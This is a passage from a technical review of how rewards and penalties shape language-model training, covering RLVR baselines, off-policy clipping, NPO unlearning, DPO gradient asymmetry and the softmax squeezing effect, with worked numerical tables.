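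When the baseline is low, most rewards exceed it, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it just did, whether or not it was a good choice. Chung and colleagues call this behaviour committal. A high baseline makes the agent non-committal, because most rewards fall below it and the agent becomes less likely to repeat its choices. They tested a baseline of −1 on a problem with two arms worth 1 and 0, so choosing either arm made the agent more likely to choose it again. In 100 runs at each of three step sizes, the agent settled on the arm worth 0 in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

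Positive-only training is more committal than negative-only training, because it never lowers the probability of the answer it has just sampled, while negative-only training never raises it. But the failure in the two-armed problem happens only when the baseline is below zero, so that even a bad choice is reinforced. Positive-only training doesn't reinforce wrong answers. Its greater risk is committing to one right answer at the expense of others, as it may with A and B.

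*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (Mei et al., 2023) explains why a baseline can prevent premature commitment. Suppose an agent using the natural policy gradient without a baseline happens to choose the same mediocre arm many times in a row. The combined probability of the other arms shrinks exponentially, so fast that the agent may never try another. If the baseline is the policy's expected reward, the favoured arm's advantage shrinks as its probability grows. The combined probability of the other arms then falls no faster than 1/t after t choices, which is slow enough that the agent will eventually try another.

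Mei and colleagues prove that with this baseline the policy reaches the best arm with probability one. Lower variance cannot be the reason, because the variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline. But reaching the best arm can take a very long time. In a simulation with 20 arms and very noisy rewards, a policy that started with a probability of 0.88 on the second-best arm needed about eight million updates to move away from it.

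These proofs don't carry over directly to language models. The natural policy gradient makes commitment worse by giving rare actions very large updates, and Chung and colleagues prove a more favourable result for the ordinary policy gradient in the two-armed problem. Language-model training also averages each update over thousands of answers, which reduces the noise. The bandit results show that methods with the same average gradient can learn different policies, but they don't show that this effect is large enough to explain the gap at pass@256.

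### Several updates from one batch

Rewarding and penalising can have different average effects once the model differs from the version that sampled the answers. Zhu and colleagues made four updates from each batch of answers, and Tang and colleagues made 16. In both cases, only the first update used answers sampled from the model being updated.

In principle, weighting each answer by the ratio of its current probability to its old probability corrects for this completely. Han and Hu prove that with the exact ratio for the whole answer, a baseline still has no effect on the average update. But training programs usually limit the ratio, because for a long answer it is a product of many token ratios and can become extremely large or small. Truncating the ratio, clipping it or discarding extreme values generally causes the baseline to change the average update.

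Suppose the current model has the probabilities in the four-answer example, but an older version sampled the answers. The older version gave A a probability of 0.1 and C a probability of 0.6, with B and D unchanged, so the exact ratio for A is 2. If the program truncates all ratios at 1, the average positive-only update becomes +0.06 for A, +0.08 for B, −0.10 for C and −0.04 for D. The average negative-only update is still +0.14, +0.07, −0.15 and −0.06, because only A's ratio exceeded the limit and this update doesn't use samples of A. Truncation therefore weakens the push towards A only in the positive-only method.

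Han and Hu's remedy starts with subtracting the group's mean reward, which cancels any constant added to all the rewards. This is enough if the program uses a single ratio for the whole answer. But PPO and GRPO use a separate ratio for each token, and limiting these ratios generally biases the average update even after the subtraction. Removing this bias also requires subtracting the average weighted gradient at each position in the text, a step known as score centring. Zhu and colleagues used neither subtraction in their positive-only and negative-only training.

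The clipping in PPO and GRPO also treats rewards and penalties differently. At the usual limits, a reward stops acting once the ratio of the token's new probability to its old one exceeds 1.2, and a penalty stops only when that ratio falls below 0.8, as *Know What You Know* (2026) derives for groups in which every answer is wrong. In the example, the reward for A stops once its probability has risen from 0.2 to 0.24, but the penalty on C continues until its probability has fallen from 0.5 to 0.4.

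Zhu and colleagues argue that clipping limits the size of an update but preserves its direction, so their analysis still holds. Clipping does preserve the direction of a single token's update, but it removes some updates from the average and leaves others in, so it can change the direction of the average.

### Answers from a fixed dataset or a much older model

When a method reuses old answers without any ratio, the baseline changes what the model learns, even with unlimited data. Its contribution is still −b times the average gradient of log p(y), but the average is now over the dataset's answers instead of the model's own, so it is no longer zero. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) prove in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that a negative baseline pulls the model towards the distribution that produced the data and a positive baseline pushes it away.

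The four-answer example shows how this makes the two methods differ. Suppose the dataset has the original proportions of answers, but training has already gone well and the model answers A two-thirds of the time, B one-third, and C and D almost never. The average positive-only update is now zero, because the model's answers match the proportions among the right answers in the dataset. The average negative-only update is about +0.47 for A, +0.23 for B, −0.50 for C and −0.20 for D, so it still pushes down C and D even though the model almost never gives them.

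Le Roux and colleagues show that this push can continue indefinitely, because making a wrong answer in the dataset less likely always improves the objective. The answer's logits can therefore keep falling, and the model eventually breaks down. Training on fresh samples avoids this problem, because the model seldom samples answers that have become unlikely. The simplest form of unlearning has the same flaw, because it only penalises a fixed set of texts.

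Le Roux and colleagues' method, TOPR, gives right answers full weight however likely the current model is to produce them. It multiplies each penalty by the ratio of the answer's current probability to its old one, capped at 1, so the penalty shrinks towards zero as the answer becomes unlikely. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, using increasingly out-of-date answers. Accuracy fell substantially under plain REINFORCE and stopped improving under PPO. DPO did better, but its accuracy was still well below TOPR's. In these experiments, training on both right and wrong answers gave higher accuracy than discarding the wrong ones.

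Another remedy is to lower the baseline. Arnal, Narozniak and colleagues (2025), in *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, study REINFORCE with an adjustable baseline and no ratio. They prove that the policy improves if the baseline is no higher than the expected reward. With rewards of 1 and 0, positive-only training (a baseline of 0) always meets this condition, while negative-only training (a baseline of 1) fails it unless every answer is right. They conclude that training on fresh samples can safely use both rewards and penalties, but training on older data benefits from giving more weight to rewards. Their experiments on bandits and on language models trained for reasoning support this.

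Two later papers, *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) and *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), interpret lowering the baseline as adding a term that trains the model to imitate the older version's answers. Imitating them keeps the model close to its data, but some of them are wrong.

*Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) independently compared GRPO with the method that uses a lower baseline, and the results were mixed. In one off-policy setting, the lower-baseline method averaged 48.4% over seven mathematics benchmarks, against 46.4% for GRPO. It scored nine points higher than GRPO on a 500-problem MATH test and 5.4 higher on GSM8K, but 4.5 lower on AMC23 and 4.3 lower on AIME 2025.

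*ASymPO* (2026) describes a related problem in systems that generate answers and update the model at the same time. The advantages in a group sum to zero, which should balance rewards against penalties. But if the current model assigns very different log-probabilities to the right and wrong answers, their contributions to the loss no longer balance, and training can become unstable.

### What the published comparisons controlled

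Zhu and colleagues kept many settings the same across their runs, but not all those that could separate methods with the same average gradient.

| Setting | Positive-only and negative-only | PPO and GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate of the language model | 0.000001 | Same |
| Clipping limits | 0.8 and 1.2 | Same |
| Updates per batch | Four | Same |
| Entropy bonus | Weight 0.0001 | Same |
| Penalty for leaving the starting model | None | Weight 0.001 |
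| Normalisation of advantages | Off | On |
| Answers used | Only right or only wrong | Both |

The comparison between positive-only and negative-only training is therefore cleaner than either method's comparison with PPO or GRPO. But these two runs still used unequal numbers of answers. If three-quarters of a batch's 8,192 answers are right, positive-only training has 6,144 to learn from and negative-only training has 2,048. Early in training on hard problems, negative-only training has more answers than positive-only training. Tang and colleagues' comparison has the same imbalance because it also divides the answers by correctness.

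The effect of this imbalance depends on how the program scales the updates. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) splits an update into the mean gradient over right answers and the mean gradient over wrong ones, each multiplied by the number of such answers. If the program adds up the updates, or divides them by the size of the full batch, the two methods have the same average update. If it divides by the number of answers it kept, their average updates have the same direction but different sizes. At a success rate of 30%, the average positive-only update would be 2.3 times as large as the negative-only one, and at 75% the negative-only update would be three times as large. The formulas in Zhu and colleagues' paper do not show which rule their program used.

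The optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, complicates this further. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by a running measure of the size of its recent gradients. This division would largely cancel a constant difference in scale, but noise raises the running measure and so makes the steps smaller. Two runs with the same learning rate can therefore take steps of different sizes. Zhu and colleagues do not name their optimiser or report how far the weights moved in each run.

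Their loss also divides each answer's update by its length in tokens, T, which breaks the equality even with fresh samples. Positive-only training then maximises the sum of p(y)/T over right answers, and negative-only training minimises the same sum over wrong ones. Short answers therefore get more weight than long ones, which pushes positive-only training towards shorter right answers and negative-only training towards longer wrong ones. Tang and colleagues saw lengths change in these directions on the distilled DeepSeek model. However, their baseline, DAPO, does not normally divide by each answer's own length, so the cause may be different.

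A direct test, which Zhu and colleagues did not run, would start with settings under which the two methods should agree in theory: new answers for every update, no clipping, no division by length, an optimiser without rescaling, and very small steps. Restoring the usual settings one at a time, with several runs of each, would then show which of them causes the gap at large k.

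## The explanation from unequal gradients

A reward gets weaker as the model learns the rewarded token, while a penalty can get stronger as the model stops using the penalised token. On one view, this difference in strength governs what a model learns. The argument comes mainly from unlearning and preference training, which use fixed datasets. It applies only partly to RLVR, where the model samples its own answers.

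### How the push on a token changes

When the sampled token has probability p, a reward and a penalty move its logit by the same amount, 1 − p, in opposite directions. But a reward raises p and a penalty lowers it, so repeated rewards move the logit less each time and repeated penalties move it more.

Suppose a token and its only alternative each start with a probability of 0.5, and each update has size 1. The table shows the token's probability, with the size of the next push on its logit in brackets. With fixed data, every update uses the token. In the on-policy column, the model samples its own tokens, and each update is averaged over the tokens it might sample.

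| Updates so far | Rewarded, fixed data | Penalised, fixed data | Penalised, on-policy average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.50) | 0.50 (0.25) |
| 1 | 0.73 (0.27) | 0.27 (0.73) | 0.38 (0.24) |
| 2 | 0.82 (0.18) | 0.08 (0.92) | 0.27 (0.20) |
| 3 | 0.87 (0.13) | 0.01 (0.99) | 0.20 (0.16) |
| 5 | 0.91 (0.09) | 0.0003 (1.00) | 0.12 (0.11) |

With on-policy sampling, the model samples the token with probability p, so the average push from penalising it is p(1 − p), which approaches zero as the token becomes rare. At a probability of 0.01, the push is 0.99 when the model samples the token, but only about 0.01 on average. Rewarding the token gives an average push of the same size, so the asymmetry disappears on average.

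The choice of loss can have the same effect as sampling. In *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) show that in supervised fine-tuning, the push on the target token's logit is always the prediction error, 1 − p, multiplied by a factor they call the gate. For a loss f(p), the gate is −f′(p) × p. The gate is 1 when the loss is −log p, but p when the loss is 1 − p, which makes the push p(1 − p). Zhu and colleagues analyse a loss of this second kind, which is why their formulas don't show penalties growing as a token becomes less likely.

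Wang and colleagues focus on rewards. A log-probability loss pushes hardest on target tokens to which the model assigns low probability, and some of these are mistakes in the data. They argue that forcing the model to learn such tokens can damage its existing knowledge. Rewards can therefore push hard too, but a reward's push on an unlikely token weakens as the token becomes more likely, while a penalty's push on an unlikely token stays near full strength.

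### Why gradient ascent ruins a model

Gradient ascent, the simplest unlearning method, lowers the log-probability of the same texts on every pass. On-policy sampling would penalise those texts less often as they became less likely, but gradient ascent keeps penalising them just as often.

A text's probability can fall suddenly. A model that has memorised a text gives most of its tokens a probability close to 1, so the first penalties are weak. In the two-token example, a token that starts at 0.99 takes just over 50 updates to fall to 0.5, and then about four more to fall below 0.01. The penalty is strongest after the model has stopped producing the text and has little left to forget.

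These late updates still change weights that the model needs for other text. *Negative Preference Optimization* (2024) describes the resulting damage as catastrophic collapse, and *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models* (2026) also links it to the lack of any bound on the objective. The size of the push explains why the updates don't fade, but the harm they do depends on how much the forgotten text and other text rely on the same weights.

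### How Negative Preference Optimization restores a brake

Negative Preference Optimization (NPO) adapts the DPO loss to unlearning. With Δ for an answer's log-ratio to the frozen reference copy, log(p/q), the DPO loss is

−log σ(βΔ(w) − βΔ(l)),

where w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one. NPO treats each text to forget as a rejected answer that has no preferred counterpart. Dropping Δ(w) and multiplying by 2/β gives

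−(2/β) log σ(−βΔ) = (2/β) log(1 + exp(βΔ)).

The derivative of this loss with respect to log p is

2 exp(βΔ) / (1 + exp(βΔ)) = 2σ(βΔ).

For gradient ascent, the derivative is 1, so an NPO update is a gradient-ascent update multiplied by the weight 2σ(βΔ). At the start of training, the model equals the reference copy, so Δ is 0 and the weight is 1. As the text becomes less likely, Δ falls and the weight approaches zero.

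| Probability relative to the reference | Weight with β = 0.1 | Weight with β = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1/2 | 0.97 | 0.70 |
| 1/10 | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| 1/100 | 0.77 | 0.03 |
| 1/1,000,000 | 0.40 | 0.000008 |

*Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) uses β = 0.9 and points out that NPO turns into gradient ascent as β approaches zero. But a large β may stop training too early, because Δ covers the whole text. If each token in a 100-token text becomes 5% less likely, the whole text becomes about 170 times less likely, and with β = 0.9 the weight drops to 0.02. The model might still reproduce the text if it always chose its most likely token.

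*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) attributes NPO's stability to the loss having a lower bound. The bound alone would not make it stable, since the loss is still lowest when the text has a probability of zero. The shrinking weight makes the probability approach zero very slowly. If gradient ascent lowers the log-probability by the same small amount at every update, NPO with β = 0.9 needs about 450 times as many updates to make a text 22,000 times less likely. With β = 0.1 it needs only 1.4 times as many, and the slowdown begins much later.

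NPO reduces the weight on each wrong answer separately, which limits its use in reinforcement learning. As Xu, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, a model that moves away from one wrong answer can produce new ones, and training then penalises those too. A new wrong answer gets close to full weight if its probability is near the reference value, and more than full weight if its probability has risen above that value.

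### The asymmetry in direct preference optimization

DPO includes a preferred answer, but several papers argue that the rejected answer dominates its updates. Let s be the weight that the two answers share in DPO's gradient, σ(βΔ(l) − βΔ(w)). Differentiating the DPO loss with respect to the two probabilities gives

−βs / p(w) for the preferred answer, and +βs / p(l) for the rejected one.

The ratio of the preferred answer's gradient to the rejected answer's is p(l)/p(w) in size, as *Gradient Imbalance in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also derives. If the preferred answer has a probability of 0.04 and the rejected one 0.01, the gradient for the rejected answer is four times as large. Training increases this imbalance by raising p(w) and lowering p(l). *3D-Properties* (2024) shows that as p(l) approaches zero, the gradient for the rejected answer grows without limit while the gradient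 for the preferred answer vanishes.

*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (2024) concludes from an analysis of these gradients that DPO lowers the probability of rejected answers faster than it raises the probability of preferred ones. The paper uses this to explain why DPO struggles to teach a model the preferred answers, and why its results depend so much on the supervised fine-tuning before it. *InfoPO* (2025) uses the same imbalance to explain likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer also becomes less likely.

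### Probabilities, logits and weights

The objection to this argument is that training changes probabilities only indirectly, by changing weights, which change logits. A small change in an answer's logit changes its probability roughly in proportion to that probability, which cancels the 1/p in the DPO gradients. The gradients with respect to the two log-probabilities are −βs and +βs, which are equal in size.

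Suppose both answers are single tokens, with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.01 as before. The softmax terms cancel in the derivative of log p(w) − log p(l), so DPO raises the preferred token's logit, lowers the rejected token's by the same amount, and leaves every other logit unchanged. The logit gradient in *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) reduces to the same result for ordinary DPO. If each of the two logits moves by 0.1, the preferred token gains about 0.004 in probability and the rejected token loses about 0.001. The preferred token gains four times what the rejected one loses, even though the gradient with respect to its probability is only a quarter as large.

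The limit that *3D-Properties* describes also looks different when the gradient is taken with respect to log-probabilities. Suppose β is 0.1, and the rejected answer has become 1,000 times less likely while the preferred answer's probability has stayed the same. The gradient with respect to the rejected answer's probability is about 670 times larger than at the start of training, but the gradient with respect to its log-probability is a third smaller.

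Longer answers bring back some asymmetry. Once two answers diverge, their tokens follow different text, so the softmax terms no longer cancel. The push on a token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the token's probability. If a preferred token has a probability of 0.9 and a rejected one 0.1, the push on the rejected token is nine times as large. But 1 − p never exceeds 1, so that push stays bounded. The effect on the weights also depends on how strongly each weight influences the two answers, which cannot be worked out from their probabilities.

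A more defensible criticism of DPO is that the shared weight s reduces the updates too slowly. It starts at 0.5 and, with β = 0.1, falls to 0.2 only when the rejected answer has become about a million times less likely, if the preferred answer's probability stays the same. Zhang and colleagues argue that in this range, updates from obviously wrong answers still destabilise training. Their method multiplies the rejected answer's term by a further weight that approaches zero as the answer's average log-probability per token falls.

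They tested it on Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a model that processes images as well as text, and averaged five runs. On MMBench, a broad test of image understanding, the method scored 89.6, compared with 84.9 for both ordinary DPO and the original model. The method also changes the supervised training that precedes DPO, so the gain doesn't come from the brake alone, although they report that most of it does.

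### Changing the balance in reinforcement learning

In RLVR, researchers have directly changed the relative strength of rewards and penalties. *Don't Let Gains FADE* provides a common measure for comparing their settings. It defines the positive mass of an update as the share of right answers multiplied by the weight on each, and the negative mass in the same way for wrong answers. The paper's variant of GRPO, AsymGRPO, does not divide by the standard deviation and divides the negative mass by a constant δ, so a δ below 1 strengthens the penalties. The table gives the ratio of positive to negative mass at two success rates.

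| Method | Ratio at 30% success | Ratio at 75% success |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of +1 and −1 | 0.43 | 3.0 |
| Weighted-REINFORCE, positive weight 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.3 |
| GRPO | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO-style training, rewards at half strength | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| AsymGRPO, δ = 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Weighted-REINFORCE therefore begins with penalties far outweighing rewards and becomes more balanced as the model improves, with the two totals equal at a success rate of 91%. On AIME 2025, Zhu and colleagues found that Weighted-REINFORCE scored 10.6% at pass@1 and 56.7% at pass@256, compared with 10.0% and 53.3% for negative-only training. The difference at 256 attempts is one problem out of 30. On MATH, Weighted-REINFORCE had the best or joint best score at every number of attempts up to 64. Their main comparison can't establish whether 0.1 is the best weight, because it includes no other weight and no run of plain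 REINFORCE, which weights rewards and penalties equally.

Tang and colleagues tried more settings on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, multiplying the advantages of either right or wrong answers by 0.2, 0.5, 2 or 5 and leaving the other kind unchanged. The course of training depended mainly on the ratio of the positive multiplier to the negative one. Doubling the rewards had much the same effect as halving the penalties, as one would expect if the optimiser cancels differences in overall scale. Stronger rewards made the training reward rise faster but reduced entropy and shortened answers. Stronger penalties had the opposite effects. A ratio of 0.5 gave the best results on the validation problems.

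The ratio of 0.5 applies to advantages that already balance within each group, so penalties had twice the total weight of rewards. Weighted-REINFORCE has this two-to-one balance only when the model succeeds 83% of the time. Both results support giving penalties more total weight than rewards, but they support different ratios.

### Stronger penalties in long training on code

The experiments in *Don't Let Gains FADE* are much longer, often 20,000 steps or more, and give a less favourable picture of penalties. The team, mostly at Meta, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 7B on worked reasoning, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 25,000 programming problems. They tested it on two versions of LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, and on AIME maths problems, which were not part of the reinforcement learning.

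| Test | GRPO pass@1 | δ = 0.5 pass@1 | GRPO pass@100 | δ = 0.5 pass@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.6 | 53.4 | 80.6 | 79.6 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 37.4 | 35.7 | 62.5 | 60.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 37.9 | 43.1 | 81.4 | 79.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 24.6 | 26.6 | 68.3 | 66.0 |

Doubling the penalties lowered pass@100 on all four tests and raised pass@1 on three, whereas Zhu and colleagues had found that penalties help most at large k. The changes are small (about nine problems at pass@100 on each version of LiveCodeBench, and less than one on each AIME test), but they provide no evidence that stronger penalties preserve diversity over long training.

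The paper explains this by the shape of the weight changes. A network's output head is the matrix that turns its internal representation of the text so far into logits. With stronger penalties, up to about 90% of the total change was in this matrix, compared with less than 10% for GRPO. The change was also close to rank 1, so it mostly shifted the logits in one fixed pattern whose strength varied with the context. A single pattern accounted for 78% to 96% of the change in methods that favoured penalties, and about 62% in GRPO.

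The pattern lowered the logits of tokens that rarely belong in a program, such as those for Chinese, Russian and Arabic text. The team found that, after removing the dominant shared direction, the internal representations of right answers were about two to four times as similar to one another as those of wrong answers. Wrong answers differ in so many ways that their individual contributions largely cancel, leaving the part they have in common. Rewards act on right answers, which are more alike, so more of the detail remains.

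Two further results support this account. After 500 steps, a single (rank-1) pattern also made up about 91% of GRPO's changes, but GRPO later moved away from it, while training with stronger penalties did not. Periodically moving the last four layers back towards their starting values erased most of the gain from AsymGRPO but helped GRPO. The effect was weaker in a 32-billion-parameter model, where a single pattern made up 46% of the change. That run used a δ of 0.8, so milder penalties may explain some of the difference.

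Stronger penalties also shift weight toward easier problems. With fresh samples and plain gradients, setting δ to 0.5 multiplies a problem's average GRPO update by 1 + P, where P is the success rate. The multiplier is 1.9 for a problem the model solves 90% of the time and 1.1 for one it solves 10% of the time. The paper treats the balance of signs and the focus on difficulty as independent, but here changing the balance also changes the focus. It also reports that more emphasis on hard problems improved pass@100 in the smaller model, so the extra weight on easy problems could account for part of the drop under stronger penalties.

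The paper's theory of entropy is less convincing than its measurements. Its formula for the change in entropy includes a term equal to the difference between positive and negative mass, multiplied by the entropy. According to the paper, this term speeds up the loss of entropy when rewards dominate, but as written it has the opposite sign. The formula also predicts a change in entropy when every answer has the same advantage, although such an update has no effect on average. In the experiments, entropy did fall further as right answers got more weight relative to wrong ones, but it was not correlated with pass@100 or learning speed.

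### When to use stronger penalties

FADE, the paper's proposed method, starts with equal masses and an emphasis on hard problems, and strengthens the penalties only after entropy has fallen below a target. On LiveCodeBench v6, the smaller model reached 40.7% at pass@1 and 68.2% at pass@100, compared with 37.4% and 62.5% for GRPO. Emphasising hard problems while keeping the masses equal produced 40.3% and 66.0%, so most of the improvement did not depend on changing the balance.

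Other researchers recommend the opposite order. Zhu and colleagues suggest negative-only training as a warm-up. Early in training, Tang and colleagues give extra weight to wrong tokens to which the model assigns high probability and right tokens to which it assigns low probability. They then reduce this weight because keeping it too long can make training collapse.

The evidence on learning speed is also inconsistent. Stronger penalties slowed the rise in training reward in Tang and colleagues' experiments, but *Don't Let Gains FADE* reports that they sped up early learning. The two studies differ in task, starting model and length of training, and neither shows which of these differences matters. The sizes of the updates are therefore not enough to predict even the speed of learning across these settings.

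### Size and direction

Gradient size best explains results on fixed datasets, where it accounts for both the collapse under gradient ascent and the remedy. In negative-only RLVR, sampling limits how much training penalises each wrong answer, but not how much it penalises wrong answers overall. On a problem the model never solves, every sampled answer is wrong, so the negative mass stays at its maximum of 1 however many individual answers training has suppressed. The average update is close to zero, because almost all the probability moves from one wrong answer to another. But finite samples leave random changes in the weights, which can accumulate and may contribute to the garbled text that Tang and colleagues observed.

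The size of a penalty does not explain why a model improves. In the example of Australia's capital, repeated penalties on Sydney make Canberra the most likely answer only because the model already gives Canberra a higher probability than Melbourne. Halving the penalty would only delay this outcome.

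## The explanation from where the removed probability goes

When a penalty makes one output less likely, other outputs become more likely. According to Zhu and colleagues, which outputs gain depends on the model's prior, and this is why penalties can improve reasoning. Researchers studying preference training and unlearning use the same softmax formula but reach a less encouraging conclusion, that a penalty can move the freed probability to the output that was already the most likely. Each conclusion holds in some cases, depending mainly on how likely the penalised output was.

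### The prior as a guide to better answers

A penalty raises every other token's logit in proportion to that token's probability. Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with a word problem whose right answer is 7. If the model writes 6 and receives a penalty, the logit of 6 falls and the logits of 7 and 2 rise, though 2 might also lead to a correct solution. If the model instead writes 7 and receives a reward, the logit of 2 falls. They conclude that penalties refine a model's existing knowledge by moving probability to plausible alternatives, while rewards suppress those alternatives.

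They contrast this with an entropy bonus, which also keeps a model's outputs varied. The bonus changes the logit of token v in proportion to −p(v)(log p(v) + H), where H is the entropy. Suppose tokens A, B, C and D have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05. The two methods change the tokens' logits as follows.

| Update of size 1 | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on A | −0.40 | +0.25 | +0.10 | +0.05 |
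| Entropy bonus | −0.31 | +0.09 | +0.13 | +0.10 |

The penalty raises B the most, in keeping with the prior, whereas the entropy bonus raises C the most and D more than B. Zhu and colleagues warn that an entropy bonus can promote implausible tokens merely because they are unlikely and suppress tokens the model is rightly confident about.

This argument assumes that the prior ranks good alternatives above bad ones. It also can't explain the gap between positive-only and negative-only training by itself, because the two methods have the same average update when the samples are fresh.

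### The squeezing effect

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so a token whose logit rises can still become less likely if another token's logit rises by more. The table shows the result of penalising each of the four tokens once, with a step of size 1.

| Penalised token | A | B | C | D | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 1.03 |
| A | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 1.15 |
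| B | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.72 |
| C | 0.73 | 0.21 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.78 |
| D | 0.71 | 0.21 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Penalising A spreads probability over the other three tokens, as Zhu and colleagues describe. Penalising any other token raises only A's probability. Penalising D, for example, raises B's logit by 0.25 but lowers B's probability from 0.25 to 0.21. D loses about 0.04 and A gains about 0.11, so most of A's gain comes from B and C, which were not penalised.

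Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland described this as the squeezing effect in 2024. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) develops the analysis in a simplified model where the internal representation of the text is fixed and training changes only the matrix that turns it into logits. In this model, penalising an output always lowers its probability and raises that of the most likely other output. The remaining outputs tend to lose probability if they were already unlikely. They lose more when the distribution is sharply peaked, and when the penalised output was itself unlikely.

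Ren attributes the effect to the softmax denominator. Training can make D less likely by lowering its logit, or by raising other logits, which increases the denominator. Raising the logit of the most likely token increases the denominator the most, so the gradient raises that logit more than any other.

### Which tokens gain from a penalty

For small steps, a short calculation gives the exact condition under which a token gains. A change in the logits changes log p(j) by the change in j's own logit minus the average change over all tokens, weighted by their probabilities. If a step of size η penalises token y, this works out for any other token j as

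change in log p(j) = η × (p(j) + p(y) − S), with S = Σ p(v)².

S is the probability that two independent draws from the distribution give the same token, so it is high when the distribution is peaked. Token j's probability rises if it is greater than S − p(y).

In the example, S is 0.435. A penalty on D sets the threshold at 0.385, which only A exceeds. A penalty on A makes the threshold negative, so every other token gains. In any distribution, a small penalty on the most likely token raises the probability of every other token, because S can never exceed the highest probability. The second most likely token gains the most.

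The threshold is much harder to reach when the model is confident. If the leader has a probability of 0.95, S is at least 0.90. Penalising a token with a probability of 0.01 then raises another token's probability only if that probability is already above about 0.89, so only the leader gains.

Zhu and colleagues therefore disagree with Ren partly because they emphasise penalties on outputs that the model produces often, while Ren emphasises penalties on outputs it would rarely produce. Preference training from a fixed dataset often penalises unlikely tokens. In RLVR, the model samples its own tokens, so a large share of the penalties falls on likely ones.

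### Repeated penalties on the same token

Even penalising the most likely output causes squeezing if the penalties continue after another output has become more likely. The next table shows the effect of repeated penalties on A, as in unlearning from a fixed dataset.

| Penalties on A so far | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.250 | 0.100 | 0.050 |
| 1 | 0.454 | 0.362 | 0.125 | 0.059 |
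| 2 | 0.266 | 0.527 | 0.143 | 0.064 |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.712 | 0.132 | 0.054 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.934 | 0.045 | 0.016 |

At first, B, C and D all gain probability. Once B is the most likely token, A is unlikely, and further penalties on A concentrate probability on B. After five penalties, C and D are less likely than they were at the start.

Some analyses of unlearning assume that the unpenalised tokens keep the same probabilities relative to one another. *Maximizing Local Entropy Where It Matters* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) does so in an appendix, which treats the penalty as lowering one logit and leaving the distances between the others unchanged. The probabilities of B, C and D would then approach 0.625, 0.25 and 0.125 as A disappears. But the loss in that analysis is the log-probability of the penalised token, and minimising it by gradient descent raises every other logit in proportion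 to its token's probability. The ratio of B's probability to C's therefore grows by a factor of exp(η × (p(B) − p(C))) with every update, rising from 2.5 to about 21 after five.

Zhai and colleagues use the assumption to argue that a model made to forget a word will switch to a synonym. The correct gradient strengthens this argument, because the most likely synonym gains more than its proportional share. To keep any single candidate from standing out, their unlearning method pulls the logits of the 5,000 most likely candidates towards a common value at each of the first few tokens of a sensitive passage.

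They tested it on TOFU, a benchmark that requires a model to forget invented authors. With Llama-3.1-8B, the method scored 0.92 on forgetting, compared with 0.63 for Negative Preference Optimization, and preserved slightly more general ability (0.616 against 0.601). The method changes which tokens training acts on as well as where their probability goes, so this comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of flattening. When they applied the method to only the most likely candidate, general ability fell almost to zero. They attribute this loss to a shift to synonyms, but that would explain poor forgetting better than a loss of general ability.

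Repeated penalties have a different effect when the model keeps generating new samples. Suppose C is the right answer and A, B and D are wrong. Training on a fixed dataset containing only A raises the probability of B to 93% and leaves C less likely than before. In RLVR, the model would start sampling B as soon as B became likely, and the verifier would mark it wrong. Penalising B would then make C more likely. The prior determines which wrong answer the model tries next, but new samples keep it from settling on the first replacement.

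### Tests on individual tokens

Tang and colleagues ran the most direct test of these predictions in RLVR. They ranked the tokens in right and wrong answers by probability and multiplied the advantages of the top or bottom 20% by 5 or by 0.2. The table compares their results with a single update in the four-token example, where entropy starts at 1.03.

| Update | Entropy in the example | Effect of strengthening such updates in RLVR |
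|---|---|---|
| Reward a likely token (A) | 0.84 | Entropy falls faster |
| Reward an unlikely token (D) | 1.27 | Entropy rises |
| Penalise a likely token (A) | 1.15 | Entropy rises |
| Penalise an unlikely token (D) | 0.81 | Entropy falls |

All four results agree with the softmax calculation. They also show that the sign of an update alone cannot predict its effect on diversity, because penalties on unlikely tokens narrow the distribution just as rewards for likely tokens do. Changing the share of tokens selected did not change the overall trends.

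Tang and colleagues also selected tokens by entropy, and found that stronger penalties at positions where the model was confident made entropy fall faster. They suggest that the model becomes more certain because it learns to suppress confident mistakes. This is hard to reconcile with their finding about likely tokens, because most tokens sampled at confident positions are likely, and penalising likely tokens should raise entropy.

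A few unusual tokens could account for the difference. If the leader at a position has a probability of 0.99, penalising it lowers its logit by only 0.01. Penalising a token with a probability of 0.01 lowers that token's logit by 0.99 and squeezes probability onto the leader. Such tokens are rare, but they would appear among the tokens at confident positions and not among the most probable 20%. If wrong answers contain more of them than right answers, squeezing could outweigh spreading. Tang and colleagues did not test this.

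These results are the basis of A3PO, their method of giving extra weight early in training to the two kinds of update that raise entropy. The weight is

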